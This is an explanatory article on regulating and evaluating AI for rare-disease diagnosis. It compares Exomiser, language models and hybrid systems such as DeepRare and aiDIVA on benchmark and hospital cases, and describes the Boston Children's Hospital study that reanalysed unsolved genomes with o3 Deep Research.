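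Finally, an update changes the system that the developers tested. When a programmer edits one rule, other engineers can read the change and work out which results it might affect. Retraining can alter all of a model's parameters at once, so old test results no longer count directly towards the rule of three. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that an update can also come after a device is on sale, because many products depend on another company's model.

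### The case for measured error rates

Rule-based software doesn't normally come with a proof like seL4's, which few developers could afford for a large program. Hospitals accept rule-based software largely because of testing and experience, and the evidence for Exomiser comes from studies like the one by Cipriani and colleagues.

A measured error rate can also be better evidence than a specification that nobody has checked against real cases. Exomiser's rule about inheritance patterns, for example, worked as written, and only a test on a patient with Stickler syndrome exposed its flaw. A trial on several hundred consecutive patients would count mistakes from every cause, including bugs as well as the database gaps and false assumptions about independence that a code review might miss entirely.

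Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify the reliability of safety-critical software in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical for every system.

Butler and Finelli's argument does not contradict this, because it concerns failure rates far lower than anyone could claim for a diagnostic program. A few hundred well-chosen cases can show whether a model names the right disease half the time or two-thirds of the time, which is often what a clinic needs to know. The available cases are much less likely to be enough to measure rare but dangerous errors. For those errors, a separate safeguard, like the Therac-20's independent circuits, is more valuable than another few hundred tests.

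### How the FDA handles updates

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States generally need new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers who retrain a model often would therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

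The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is nonbinding. Like the December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should list a limited number of specific changes and link each one to a test, with the pass mark fixed beforehand. For example, a company that makes facial-analysis software might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs and release a new version only if its top-10 recall on fresh cases has not fallen in any age group. Other suitable changes include accepting images from a new type of scanner, or extending use to a subgroup within the population the FDA originally authorised. The device must keep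 its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn software that ranks skin diseases into software that chooses treatments.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new application, and a company that ignores its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order. Manufacturers should also state in the labelling that updates may change the device's performance. The FDA is willing to consider plans for models that update automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. Brown and Szewczyk report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the August version of the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application.

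These plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on another company's language model can't easily describe the supplier's next update in advance. On 18 August 2026, the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on this and other problems. The paper proposes no new policy, and comments are open until 19 October.

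According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is concerned that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Even if exhaustive testing is impossible, a sample can still support a limit on the error rate if it represents the patients the device will be used on. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is considering standard tests of the finished device, followed by confirmation with real patient data, clinicians or prospective studies. After release, manufacturers might repeat the standard tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of the output. The agency may accept more uncertainty before sale in return for this monitoring, although Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, says it has been reluctant to do so in the past.

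Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set pass marks for a device whose output varies. They could set a maximum rate for each dangerous kind of error, then use the rule of three to calculate the smallest test that could support that limit.

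## Rule-based tools, language models and combinations compared on rare-disease cases

Several research groups have run rule-based programs and language models on the same rare-disease patients. The groups reached different conclusions about which does better, largely because they gave the programs different information, counted right answers differently and chose patients with different diseases.

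### Exomiser against seven language models

In February 2026, Reese and colleagues published a comparison of Exomiser with seven language models on the cases of 5,213 patients with 378 genetic diseases. Curators had taken the patients' signs from 726 publications and coded them as HPO terms. None of the programs received DNA data. Exomiser read the codes directly. For the language models, software turned the same codes into a short text giving the patient's sex, age and the signs doctors had found or ruled out.

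Free-text answers are hard to score. In one published case, a woman had a heart attack linked to her pregnancy, and GPT-4's suggestions included two other heart complications of pregnancy. Both were wrong, but a lenient scorer might accept one. In a study of cases from the same journal series, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores. Reese and colleagues therefore had software match each suggestion to an entry in the Mondo disease catalogue.

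A suggestion counted as right if it was the recorded disease or a slightly broader condition that includes it. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as right for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, because no program had the genetic data needed to identify the subtype. The same rule applied to Exomiser. The software found a Mondo entry for 94% of the language models' suggestions. The rest could not count as right, so the models may have lost credit for a few cases.

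| Program | Right disease first | In the first 3 | In the first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best language model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser's lead over o1-preview was 12 percentage points when the correct diagnosis had to be ranked first and 22 when it could be anywhere in the top ten, so reading further down o1-preview's list added comparatively few correct diagnoses. Exomiser led both among patients with few recorded signs and among those with many.

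The language models are now old. The OpenAI models date from August and September 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. The researchers did not train them further for the task. Several of the researchers also develop Exomiser, and some work on the HPO and the collection of cases. The test suited Exomiser because experts had already put the evidence into the form it uses.

The test put Exomiser at a disadvantage in one respect, because it left out the DNA data that hospitals normally use with the tool. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,877 solved cases from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, in which Exomiser had both symptoms and DNA data. It ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases and in the first ten in 93.6%.

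### RaDaR's claim to first place

RaDaR, the open model trained on real and synthetic rare-disease cases, appears to overturn this result. Chen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the right disease was among its first five suggestions in 48.17% of the cases from Reese and colleagues. They say it outperformed every other language model and every rule-based program they tested, including Exomiser.

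Reese and colleagues gave no top-5 recall for Exomiser, but it must lie between the 46.3% for the top three places and the 58.5% for the top ten. The fourth to tenth places added 12.2 points, an average of 1.7 each, and higher places usually add more than lower ones. If the fourth and fifth places added at least the average, Exomiser's top-5 recall would be at least 49.8%, so it was probably still slightly ahead of RaDaR by the original scoring.

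Chen and colleagues ran Exomiser themselves and must have got a lower figure. Different scoring could explain this. For published case reports, they accepted a broader disease name only if fewer than ten disorders came under it, while for hospital records they accepted only the exact disease or a synonym. They describe no separate rule in their methods for the cases from Reese and colleagues.

If Reese and colleagues had required the exact subtype, Exomiser would have scored lower, because it lists subtypes separately and a patient's signs rarely show which one is right. For example, variants in any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome, so its subtypes could fill all five places on Exomiser's list without including the patient's own. Reese and colleagues would have counted that list as a success.

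The two groups may also have used slightly different sets of patients. Chen and colleagues report 5,213 cases in their text but 5,627 in a summary of their benchmarks. They acknowledge they can't rule out test-set contamination.

RaDaR still scored much higher than o1-preview, which found the right disease in only 36.8% of cases even with ten suggestions. Unless the scoring explains most of that difference, language models have greatly narrowed Exomiser's lead on coded signs. Rule-based programs remain competitive on other collections. On RareBench, a public set of about 1,200 coded cases, Chen and colleagues found that LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any other program, including the language models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best at placing the right disease in the top five, with 55.02%, followed by RaDaR with 53.93%.

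### Why full hospital records reverse the ranking

In most hospitals, doctors record a patient's signs only as ordinary sentences in their notes, alongside test results, treatments and family history. A language model can read these notes directly, but Exomiser needs a person or another program to convert the signs into HPO terms first.

Chen and colleagues tested how converting patient records into HPO terms affects diagnosis, using the records of 211 patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. They cut each record off just before the diagnosis first appeared. RaDaR included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 66.92% of patients when given the remaining text, but for 35.07% when given only the HPO terms that software had extracted from that text. The model and the patients were the same, so the conversion had reduced its success rate by nearly half.

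Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, compared another purpose-trained model, RareSeek-R1, with GPT-5 and Exomiser. The table shows how often each ranked the right disease first. For the hospital patients, the language models read the full records, while Exomiser received automatically extracted terms.

| Patients | RareSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Exomiser |
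|---|---|---|---|
| 283 from hospitals outside the training data | 71.9% | 57.8% | 4.6% |
| 1,197 from RareBench, already coded | 39.2% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

On RareBench, RareSeek-R1 and Exomiser listed the correct diagnosis among their top ten about equally often, at 57.7% and 57.5%. The newest general-purpose model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

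Exomiser's very low score on hospital records reflects the extraction software as much as Exomiser itself. Yang and colleagues showed this with a larger set of 4,306 records by keeping only the extracted terms that matched the HPO profile of the patient's confirmed disease. Among patients with more than four matching terms, the share with the right disease in Exomiser's first five results rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. Before this filtering, matching terms made up only 13.6% of those extracted for these patients.

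No clinic could use this filter, because it requires knowing the diagnosis, but the result suggests how much Exomiser could gain if an expert selected the important signs. Filtering did not help in more than half of the records, where the software had found at most one relevant term.

The comparison is also unequal because the full record contains more evidence. Yang and colleagues note that when software reduces a record to HPO terms, it loses information such as family history, imaging, response to treatment and even the patient's genetic findings. Exomiser can use genetic findings, but it did not receive them in this test.

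Language models also do much better when they have test results. Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR two versions of published case reports. Its first five suggestions included the right disease in 42.53% of cases when the text stopped before any diagnostic test, such as genome sequencing, and in 70.34% when the text continued up to the diagnosis. A hospital that wants early suggestions should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

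To examine when RaDaR could have helped, the team also gave it the records of 113 patients with confirmed rare diseases as they stood after each visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR named the disease at least one visit before doctors first documented a suspicion of it. In 26% it did so at the same visit, and in 13% it had not named the disease by then. The average lead was 1.87 months (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.21 months).

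These gains are only potential, because the model could list up to ten diseases at each visit and the doctors would not have known which to pursue. Everyone in the study had a rare disease, so the study could not measure how many needless tests such lists would cause for patients without one.

### Unsolved cases and ordinary hospital notes

Patients whom many doctors have failed to diagnose are a harder test. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a study of 90 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who were in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for such people. Doctors had eventually diagnosed all of them, after a median of 7.6 years. The researchers gave two language models the network's summary of each patient's case, which included the clinical history, family history and earlier investigations.

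ChatGPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of the patients, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, did so for 10.0%. The rate for the earlier clinical review was 5.6%. ChatGPT-4o gave a diagnosis that the scoring doctors considered helpful in 23.3% of cases, and Llama did in 16.7%. ChatGPT-4o took about five seconds and cost three cents per patient.

These rates correspond to 12, 9 and 5 of the 90 patients, so the lead over the clinicians is only a few people. With samples this small, the true rate could be from about 8% to 22% for ChatGPT-4o and from about 2% to 12% for the clinical review. The models may also have benefited from hindsight. Doctors diagnosed the patients between 2016 and 2024, and a model trained towards the end of that period could have learned about diseases that nobody had described when the first patients arrived. Even so, a cheap check that finds a few more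 diagnoses among such patients could be worthwhile, provided that doctors have the resources to investigate the wrong suggestions.

MIMIC-RD, the test by Eiz AlDin and colleagues on ordinary hospital notes, used a less selected group of patients. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a correct disease first for 19.3% of them. Patients usually had at least one sign from the profile of their disease, so missing information was not the main problem. But a single sign can belong to more than 1,000 diseases, and the models had to pick out the relevant signs from a very long list. Some signs on that list probably came from whatever had brought the patient to hospital, which may not have been the rare disease.

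Training on general medical text did not solve this problem. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training, ranked the right disease first for only 11.0% of patients. Reese and colleagues also found that all three of their medical models did worse than all four general ones. RaDaR and RareSeek-R1 did better after training on actual rare-disease cases, so the kind of medical text seems to matter more than the amount.

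### Why reported accuracy varies so much

The review by Nguyen and colleagues combined 19 results for language models and systems built around them, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. That average is a poor guide to any particular hospital, because nearly all of the variation between the results (99.6%) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

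The most important difference they found was the choice of test cases. The table gives the scores of language models working without outside sources or further training, and the share of very rare diseases (those affecting fewer than one person in a million) in each collection. Reese and colleagues took their cases from the Phenopacket Store collection.

| Collection | Very rare diseases | Right disease first |
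|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 19.9–23.6% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32.3–46.0% |
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |

Rarity explains only part of the pattern. MAC Medline and RareBench have almost the same share of very rare diseases, yet models scored about twice as high on RareBench. MAC Medline has one patient for each of its 301 diseases. RareBench has several patients for many of its diseases, so a model that can diagnose one of these diseases gets credit for it repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues looked for this pattern only after their planned analyses did not explain the variation, and they could find the prevalence of only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

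The pooled score for systems in the review was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. This 30-point gap is much larger than the 12-point gap between Exomiser and o1-preview. A developer could make a weak system look better than a strong one by testing it on an easier collection, so systems can only be ranked by their scores on the same cases.

Systems that had further training or could consult outside sources ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. In the Phenopacket Store, for example, language models alone reached at most 23.6%, while RareSeek-R1 reached 41.4% when it could look up the links between diseases and signs in a network of data from Orphanet, OMIM and similar databases. Exomiser reached 35.5%, although the two studies scored answers differently. Exomiser uses much the same databases, so the language model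 apparently did best when it could use records compiled for rule-based software.

Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as being at high risk of bias. For 18, one reason was that the test cases might have been in the model's training data. None of the studies followed new patients to see whether the software led to an earlier diagnosis, and no outside group had repeated any of them.

### How DeepRare combines a language model with other tools

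DeepRare, which Weike Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, is the most prominent attempt to combine rule-based tools with language models. It is an agentic system, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps instead of answering at once. A doctor can submit a written description, HPO terms or a file of DNA variants.

If the doctor submits text, DeepRare first extracts the patient's signs and converts them into HPO terms. A language model called the host then coordinates separate modules for the signs, the DNA and the search for medical knowledge. These modules can use other software, such as PubCaseFinder, which matches a patient's HPO terms with published cases and disease databases. Another component searches a bank of past cases for similar patients. The host proposes diagnoses, tests them against the retrieved evidence and can revise them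 over several rounds. It then returns a ranked list of diagnoses, with an explanation and links to the evidence for each.

This design makes it easy to add new knowledge without changing the host model. According to BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), DeepRare needs little training, and its developers can update its sources as researchers discover new links between genes and diseases. But the system is slow, taking 5 to 10 minutes per case when Chen and colleagues tried it.

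On seven public collections, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in about 57% of cases from HPO terms alone. Nguyen and colleagues put the baseline language model at about 26%. With exome data added, DeepRare reached 69.1%, though possibly on different patients. Its results varied widely by collection, from 29% on one drawn from hospital records to 73% on RAMEDIS, which averages more than eight patients per disease. Global Genes' *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that DeepRare matched or beat leading diagnostic software and outperformed experienced specialists at identifying diseases from complex lists of signs. Such a list leaves out much of what a specialist normally uses, including the examination and the chance to ask another question.

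Language models sometimes invent references, so DeepRare's developers had specialists check the ones it gave. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that ten rare-disease specialists reviewed 180 randomly chosen cases from eight datasets, with three specialists per case. The references were 95.4% accurate on average. That is a good result, but if errors were independent, an answer with ten references would still contain at least one inaccurate reference about 38% of the time.

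A diagnosis can also be wrong even when its references are accurate. An article may correctly state that a disease causes seizures and poor coordination when something else is causing those symptoms in the patient. The check measured whether a doctor can trust the citations, and only recall on cases with known answers shows how often the diagnosis is right.

Chen and colleagues later compared DeepRare with RaDaR on records from three Chinese hospitals. The table shows how often each system included the right disease in its first five suggestions. The DeepRare figures are calculated from the gaps they reported.

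| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, HPO terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing Hospital | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

DeepRare trailed RaDaR by 21 to 35 percentage points when RaDaR could read the full text. When RaDaR had only HPO terms, the two were roughly equal, and DeepRare was slightly ahead at the two smaller hospitals. So most of the gap seems to come from converting the text into HPO terms. Chen and colleagues looked at individual cases and likewise attributed part of the gap to wrongly extracted signs and to important information that HPO terms could not express.

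The team tested an incomplete version of DeepRare in May 2026, because PubCaseFinder was unavailable and they had only part of the original bank of past cases. They were also comparing a rival system with their own. Still, the missing components could hardly have restored information that the conversion had already discarded.

### How aiDIVA uses a language model after ranking the DNA

*aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of Tübingen that starts with the patient's DNA and uses a language model later. The system looks for the variant that causes the disease, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores for naming a disease.

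Three methods first rank the variants. One is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which the team trained on about 155,000 known harmful and harmless variants. The other two are simple hand-written points systems, one for dominant and one for recessive diseases. For example, a variant gets one point if it is absent from a large population database, one if its gene is in OMIM and one if the ClinVar database lists it as harmful. Matching signs add one point plus the square root of their number, so a variant that meets all three criteria and has four matching signs scores six.

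GPT-4o then receives the ten best candidates from each method, along with the patient's signs, age and sex, and picks the three most likely. Another random forest combines all the rankings and the language model's choices into a final list.

aiDIVA ranked the correct variant in its top three for 97.4% of 3,041 patients whose cases experts had already solved. This figure overstates its performance, because its scoring gives points to variants listed in ClinVar, where the answer may already be recorded. The team therefore also tested it on 1,014 patients diagnosed after training, whose variants had not been in ClinVar or a similar database when the team trained the system. It ranked the correct variant in its top three for 93.3% of them.

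Both groups contained only solved cases, and the larger one excluded patients with large structural changes in their DNA. Boceck and colleagues note that for most rare genetic diseases, genome sequencing still fails to produce a diagnosis in more than 60% of patients, and the study does not show whether aiDIVA would help these patients.

The team reports that aiDIVA also outperformed Exomiser, LIRICAL and two other programs on these patients. In all the main comparisons here, the researchers who ran the test found that their own program, or one that some of them had helped develop, came out ahead. DeepRare did well in its developers' study but trailed when the RaDaR team tested it. A hospital would learn more from a comparison by people who had built none of the programs.

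### How errors multiply along a chain

DeepRare and aiDIVA both work in stages, and a mistake at an early stage can spoil everything that follows. If a patient gets the right diagnosis only when every stage succeeds, the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

overall rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each stage's rate must be calculated from the cases in which all earlier stages succeeded. The formula is then exact, even if the stages are not independent. This example uses invented figures and starts with 1,000 patients.

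| Stage | Success rate | Patients still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Software extracts the decisive signs | 90% | 900 |
| A search finds the right disease | 90% | 810 |
| A language model ranks it in the first five | 85% | 689 |
| A doctor orders the test that confirms it | 90% | 620 |

No stage fails for more than 15% of the patients who reach it, but the whole chain fails for 38% of patients. Improving only the language model has limited value. Even if it never made a mistake, only 729 of the 1,000 patients would get the right diagnosis, because the other stages would still fail for the rest.

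Small error rates also add up within a single stage. If software coded each sign correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every sign right for only 44% of patients with 16 signs, the average number in the cases from Reese and colleagues. Many programs can tolerate a wrong term, but LIRICAL's penalties show that one serious mistake can push the right disease far down the ranking.

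In Boceck and colleagues' results for aiDIVA, the random forest ranked the right variant in its top ten for 2,890 of the 3,041 patients. On this route, GPT-4o could choose only from those ten candidates, so it could not identify the right variant for the other 151.

The random forest had already ranked the right variant in the top three for 2,528 patients, and GPT-4o left the gene out of its own top three in 193 of these cases. For the other 362 patients, the random forest had ranked the variant between fourth and tenth, and GPT-4o moved the gene into the top three in 299 cases. Overall, GPT-4o's choices raised the number of successes from 2,528 to 2,634.

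| Result | Patients | Share of all 3,041 |
|---|---|---|
| In the random forest's first ten | 2,890 | 95.0% |
| In the random forest's first three | 2,528 | 83.1% |
| In GPT-4o's three | 2,634 | 86.6% |

The two stages succeeded in 95.0% and 91.1% of the cases that reached them, for an overall success rate of 86.6%. Adding the language model gave a net improvement of 3.5 percentage points over the random forest's top three, but it made the result worse for 193 patients.

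When the team sent the same prompts again for those 193 patients, GPT-4o included the right gene for 53 of them. When they instead added information about how severely each variant was likely to affect its gene, GPT-4o included the right gene for 79. Some of that improvement would therefore have come from running the model again. But repetition did not always help. In a separate sample that the team ran five times, 7% of the easier cases and 13% of the harder ones failed every time.

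aiDIVA's final success rate of 97.4% is higher than the 95.0% that the random forest allowed into the next stage. This is possible because the points systems rank the variants separately. At least 70 patients had the right variant in the final three even though the random forest had left it out of its first ten. A chain loses a patient when any stage fails, whereas separate routes lose one only if they all fail or if the final ranking ignores the route that succeeded.

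DeepRare could use the same principle by giving its host model the original notes as well as the HPO terms. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar system that combines a rule-based ranking with RaDaR's reading of the full text. These systems would also be easier to check if they showed the extracted signs and the candidates just below the cutoff, because a doctor who reviews only the final list cannot see what an earlier stage discarded.

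## How Boston Children's Hospital turned model suggestions into confirmed diagnoses

The comparisons so far used patients whose diagnoses doctors already knew, so researchers could score a suggestion by looking up the answer. Jaech and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*, tried a language model on 376 cases that earlier genetic analysis had failed to solve. A suggestion counted as a diagnosis only after experts accepted it, a certified laboratory confirmed it and the family received the result. The study, published in *NEJM AI* on 18 June 2026, reports 18 such diagnoses.

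The researchers came from OpenAI, Harvard University and the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's Hospital. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model from 2025 that searches the web and writes a report with references.

Old cases are worth reopening because researchers keep linking more genes to diseases, but few laboratories do this routinely. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 28 laboratories in which only one reanalysed any data automatically and most waited for a doctor to ask.

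### From the case file to a proposal

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how the team prepared a file for each case, without identifying details. The file contained HPO terms, basic facts such as age, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a table of DNA variants. The table gave each variant's rarity, predicted effect on the protein, classification in the ClinVar database and data quality. Most files also covered both parents, which shows whether the child inherited a variant or it is new in the child.

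The team had rejected most of the patient's variants by this point. Alan Beggs, director of the Manton Center, explained in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded discussion of the study, that the full table for one person has perhaps 500,000 rows. An analyst removes variants that are common in the population, which leaves several thousand, sometimes as many as 10,000. As with Exomiser, a filter that is too strict can discard the right answer before anyone considers it.

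The model then had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and show how the patient's signs, the inheritance pattern and the literature supported it. The prompt included warnings about common mistakes, such as trusting a variant that the sequencing machine had read only a few times. Beggs said that the model usually named between two and half a dozen candidates, and that sometimes none was right. ABC News reported that a case took about six to ten minutes, according to the researchers.

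### Expert review and the ACMG/AMP criteria

At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They could reject a candidate if it did not fit the patient's signs or family, or if the cited articles did not support the argument for it. Catherine Brownstein, the scientific director of the centre's gene discovery group, said that an analyst working by hand may spend several hours on a variant before finding a reason to rule it out.

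The reviewers classified variants using criteria published in 2015 by two US professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The five classes are pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain. In the Boston study, only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants could count as a diagnosis.

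The criteria weight each piece of evidence, and rules specify which combinations are enough for each class. Brownstein, Madden and colleagues (2026) describe an example from a separate study at the same centre in *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey*. A boy had nemaline myopathy, an inherited muscle disease, and a test found an extra DNA letter in one of his two copies of the gene *RYR1*. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, so one extra letter garbles everything after it and usually cuts the protein short.

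If losing the protein is a known cause of disease, the criteria treat such a variant as very strong evidence. Extreme rarity in the general population would add moderate evidence, and together these would make the variant "likely pathogenic". Another moderate item, such as finding the same variant in other patients whose second copy of the gene was also damaged, would make it "pathogenic", the class the boy's variant received.

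Yet this variant did not explain the boy's illness. His father also had it but was healthy, because this kind of damage to *RYR1* generally causes disease only when both copies of the gene are affected. The class describes only the variant, so reviewers still have to decide whether that variant explains a particular patient's illness.

The same test had found a variant of uncertain significance in another muscle gene, *KLHL40*. Brownstein and colleagues eventually traced the boy's disease to variants on both copies of that gene, and RNA from his muscle supported the diagnosis. Under the Boston study's rules, an uncertain variant could not have counted until new evidence raised its classification. The rules therefore reduce false diagnoses but delay some true ones.

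One of the model's most surprising suggestions was that a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* might explain a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. Brownstein was incredulous at first, but the model had found a paper from about 2000 that recommended considering the gene, and other papers that suggested a mechanism. The team is now investigating the hypothesis, but the case is not among the 18 because there is no experimental evidence that changes in *S1PR1* cause vitiligo.

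### Laboratory confirmation and the result for the family

A candidate that passed review went to a laboratory certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 US law that sets standards for laboratories whose results doctors use to care for patients. The standards cover matters such as staff qualifications and quality control, and for many tests the laboratory must regularly analyse samples without being told the correct results. Research laboratories do not normally have this certification.

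To confirm a genetic finding, a clinical laboratory typically tests for the variant again, often in a fresh sample or with another method. Retesting can reveal sequencing errors and mix-ups between patients' samples. The laboratory usually also classifies the variant itself before issuing a report, so it may disagree with the researchers' interpretation.

Finally, the clinical team gave the family the result. A doctor who knows the patient may still see that the diagnosis does not fit. In another reanalysis project at the hospital, Rockowitz and colleagues also found practical obstacles, because some of the doctors had left and patients were hard to contact again.

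Kyra, one of the 18 patients, first showed muscle weakness at age nine. About a week before her 28th birthday, a genetic counsellor told her she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in muscle. It has no cure, but she told ABC News that the diagnosis had brought clarity and closure.

### Trials on cases with known answers

Before trying the unsolved cases, the team refined the process on solved ones. Because a model's answer can change from run to run, the researchers ran each case twice and counted the cases in which both answers were right. In a varied set of rare conditions, the model found the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases, or 94% (95% confidence interval about 84–98%). For neuromuscular diseases, it was right both times in 45 of 57 cases, or 79% (about 67–88%). A third set contained 15 genomes from long-read sequencing,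 which reads DNA in longer pieces. The model found the right gene in all 15 but both disease-causing variants in only 12.

These rates probably overstate how well the model would do on new cases. Suyash Shringarpure, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the study, said the team studied the model's mistakes on known cases and revised the prompt until the model got 80–90% right. The solved cases therefore served partly as tuning data. As in the main aiDIVA test, the ClinVar classifications in the variant table may also have revealed some answers.

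However, the recorded answers were not always complete. Brownstein recalled that the model seemed to get one of 20 solved cases wrong. When the team looked again, they found that the patient had two relevant variants. The model had named both, but the experts had considered only one.

The model also gave a confidence score with its answers. For cases it consistently got right, the minimum score averaged 85.6, compared with 42.1 for wrong or "unknown" answers. OpenAI notes that these scores were not calibrated probabilities. The researchers calculated the 85.6 average only from correct answers, so it does not show how often answers with that score were right.

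When few of a model's answers are right, a high score is less likely to mark a right one, even if the scores separate right from wrong answers well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives high scores to 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, 810 of the 820 high-scoring answers will be right, or 99%. If only 50 are right, which is more like the situation with unsolved cases, 45 of the 140 high-scoring answers will be right, or 32%. The team used the scores to direct reviewers to the most promising candidates, not as evidence for a diagnosis.

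### 18 diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases

The unsolved cases came from four groups of patients. Many had already been through several analysis programs and discussions among specialists.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |
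| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9–7.5% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, which had by far the lowest yield. In the other 176 cases, the team made 16 diagnoses, or 9.1%. The psychosis group had the highest yield, but the group was so small that its true yield could be almost anything up to 40%.

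Some news coverage left out the cases that remained unsolved. ABC News, for instance, wrote that the researchers had reviewed the genetic data of 18 patients.

Seven diagnoses were "rediscoveries", meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them but the team's records did not include them. OpenAI counts these seven among the 18. The study's abstract lists them separately and does not make clear whether the two groups overlap. If OpenAI's count is right, 11 diagnoses (2.9% of the cases) were new to everyone.

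The rediscoveries are still useful evidence, because an outside diagnosis shows the model's suggestion was right when the reviewers did not know the answer. They also show how scattered medical records can keep a case open after someone has solved it. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a much simpler program that regularly checked old files against those databases might have flagged it.

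Although prompted for a single-gene explanation, the model sometimes named two genes. For one patient, variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped explain both muscle and developmental problems. LIRICAL scores each disease separately and has no step for combining two diagnoses.

### The deletion that was missing from the table

In one of the early-psychosis cases, the model proposed a genetic change that was not listed in its input table. The table did contain a run of low-quality results on chromosome 22. This can happen when one of the two copies of a chromosome is missing a stretch of DNA, because the sequencing machine then has half as much DNA to read there.

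The child also had heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. The model connected these with the poor data and suggested a deletion at chromosome position 22q11.2, which causes DiGeorge syndrome. Whole-genome sequencing then confirmed the deletion.

The case is impressive, but poor data often has no genetic cause. If sequencing had found both copies intact, the model's report would have been a convincingly argued hallucination. The reviewers could judge whether the idea was worth testing, but they needed new data to find out whether it was true. The team did not systematically evaluate large deletions and similar changes, so the study does not report how often the model wrongly suggests them.

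### An estimate of the review load

The study did not count the false leads that people had to examine. The figures below are rough estimates calculated from Beggs's remark about two to half a dozen candidates per case.

| | Two candidates per case | Six candidates per case |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in 376 cases | 752 | 2,256 |
| Candidates per diagnosis (18) | 42 | 125 |
| Candidates per diagnosis new to everyone (11) | 68 | 205 |

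At least two people reviewed each candidate. If each spent half an hour on it, which is purely an assumption, the team would have needed 42 to 125 working hours per diagnosis. The real figure could be much lower, since an expert can dismiss some candidates in minutes, or higher if many required a literature search.

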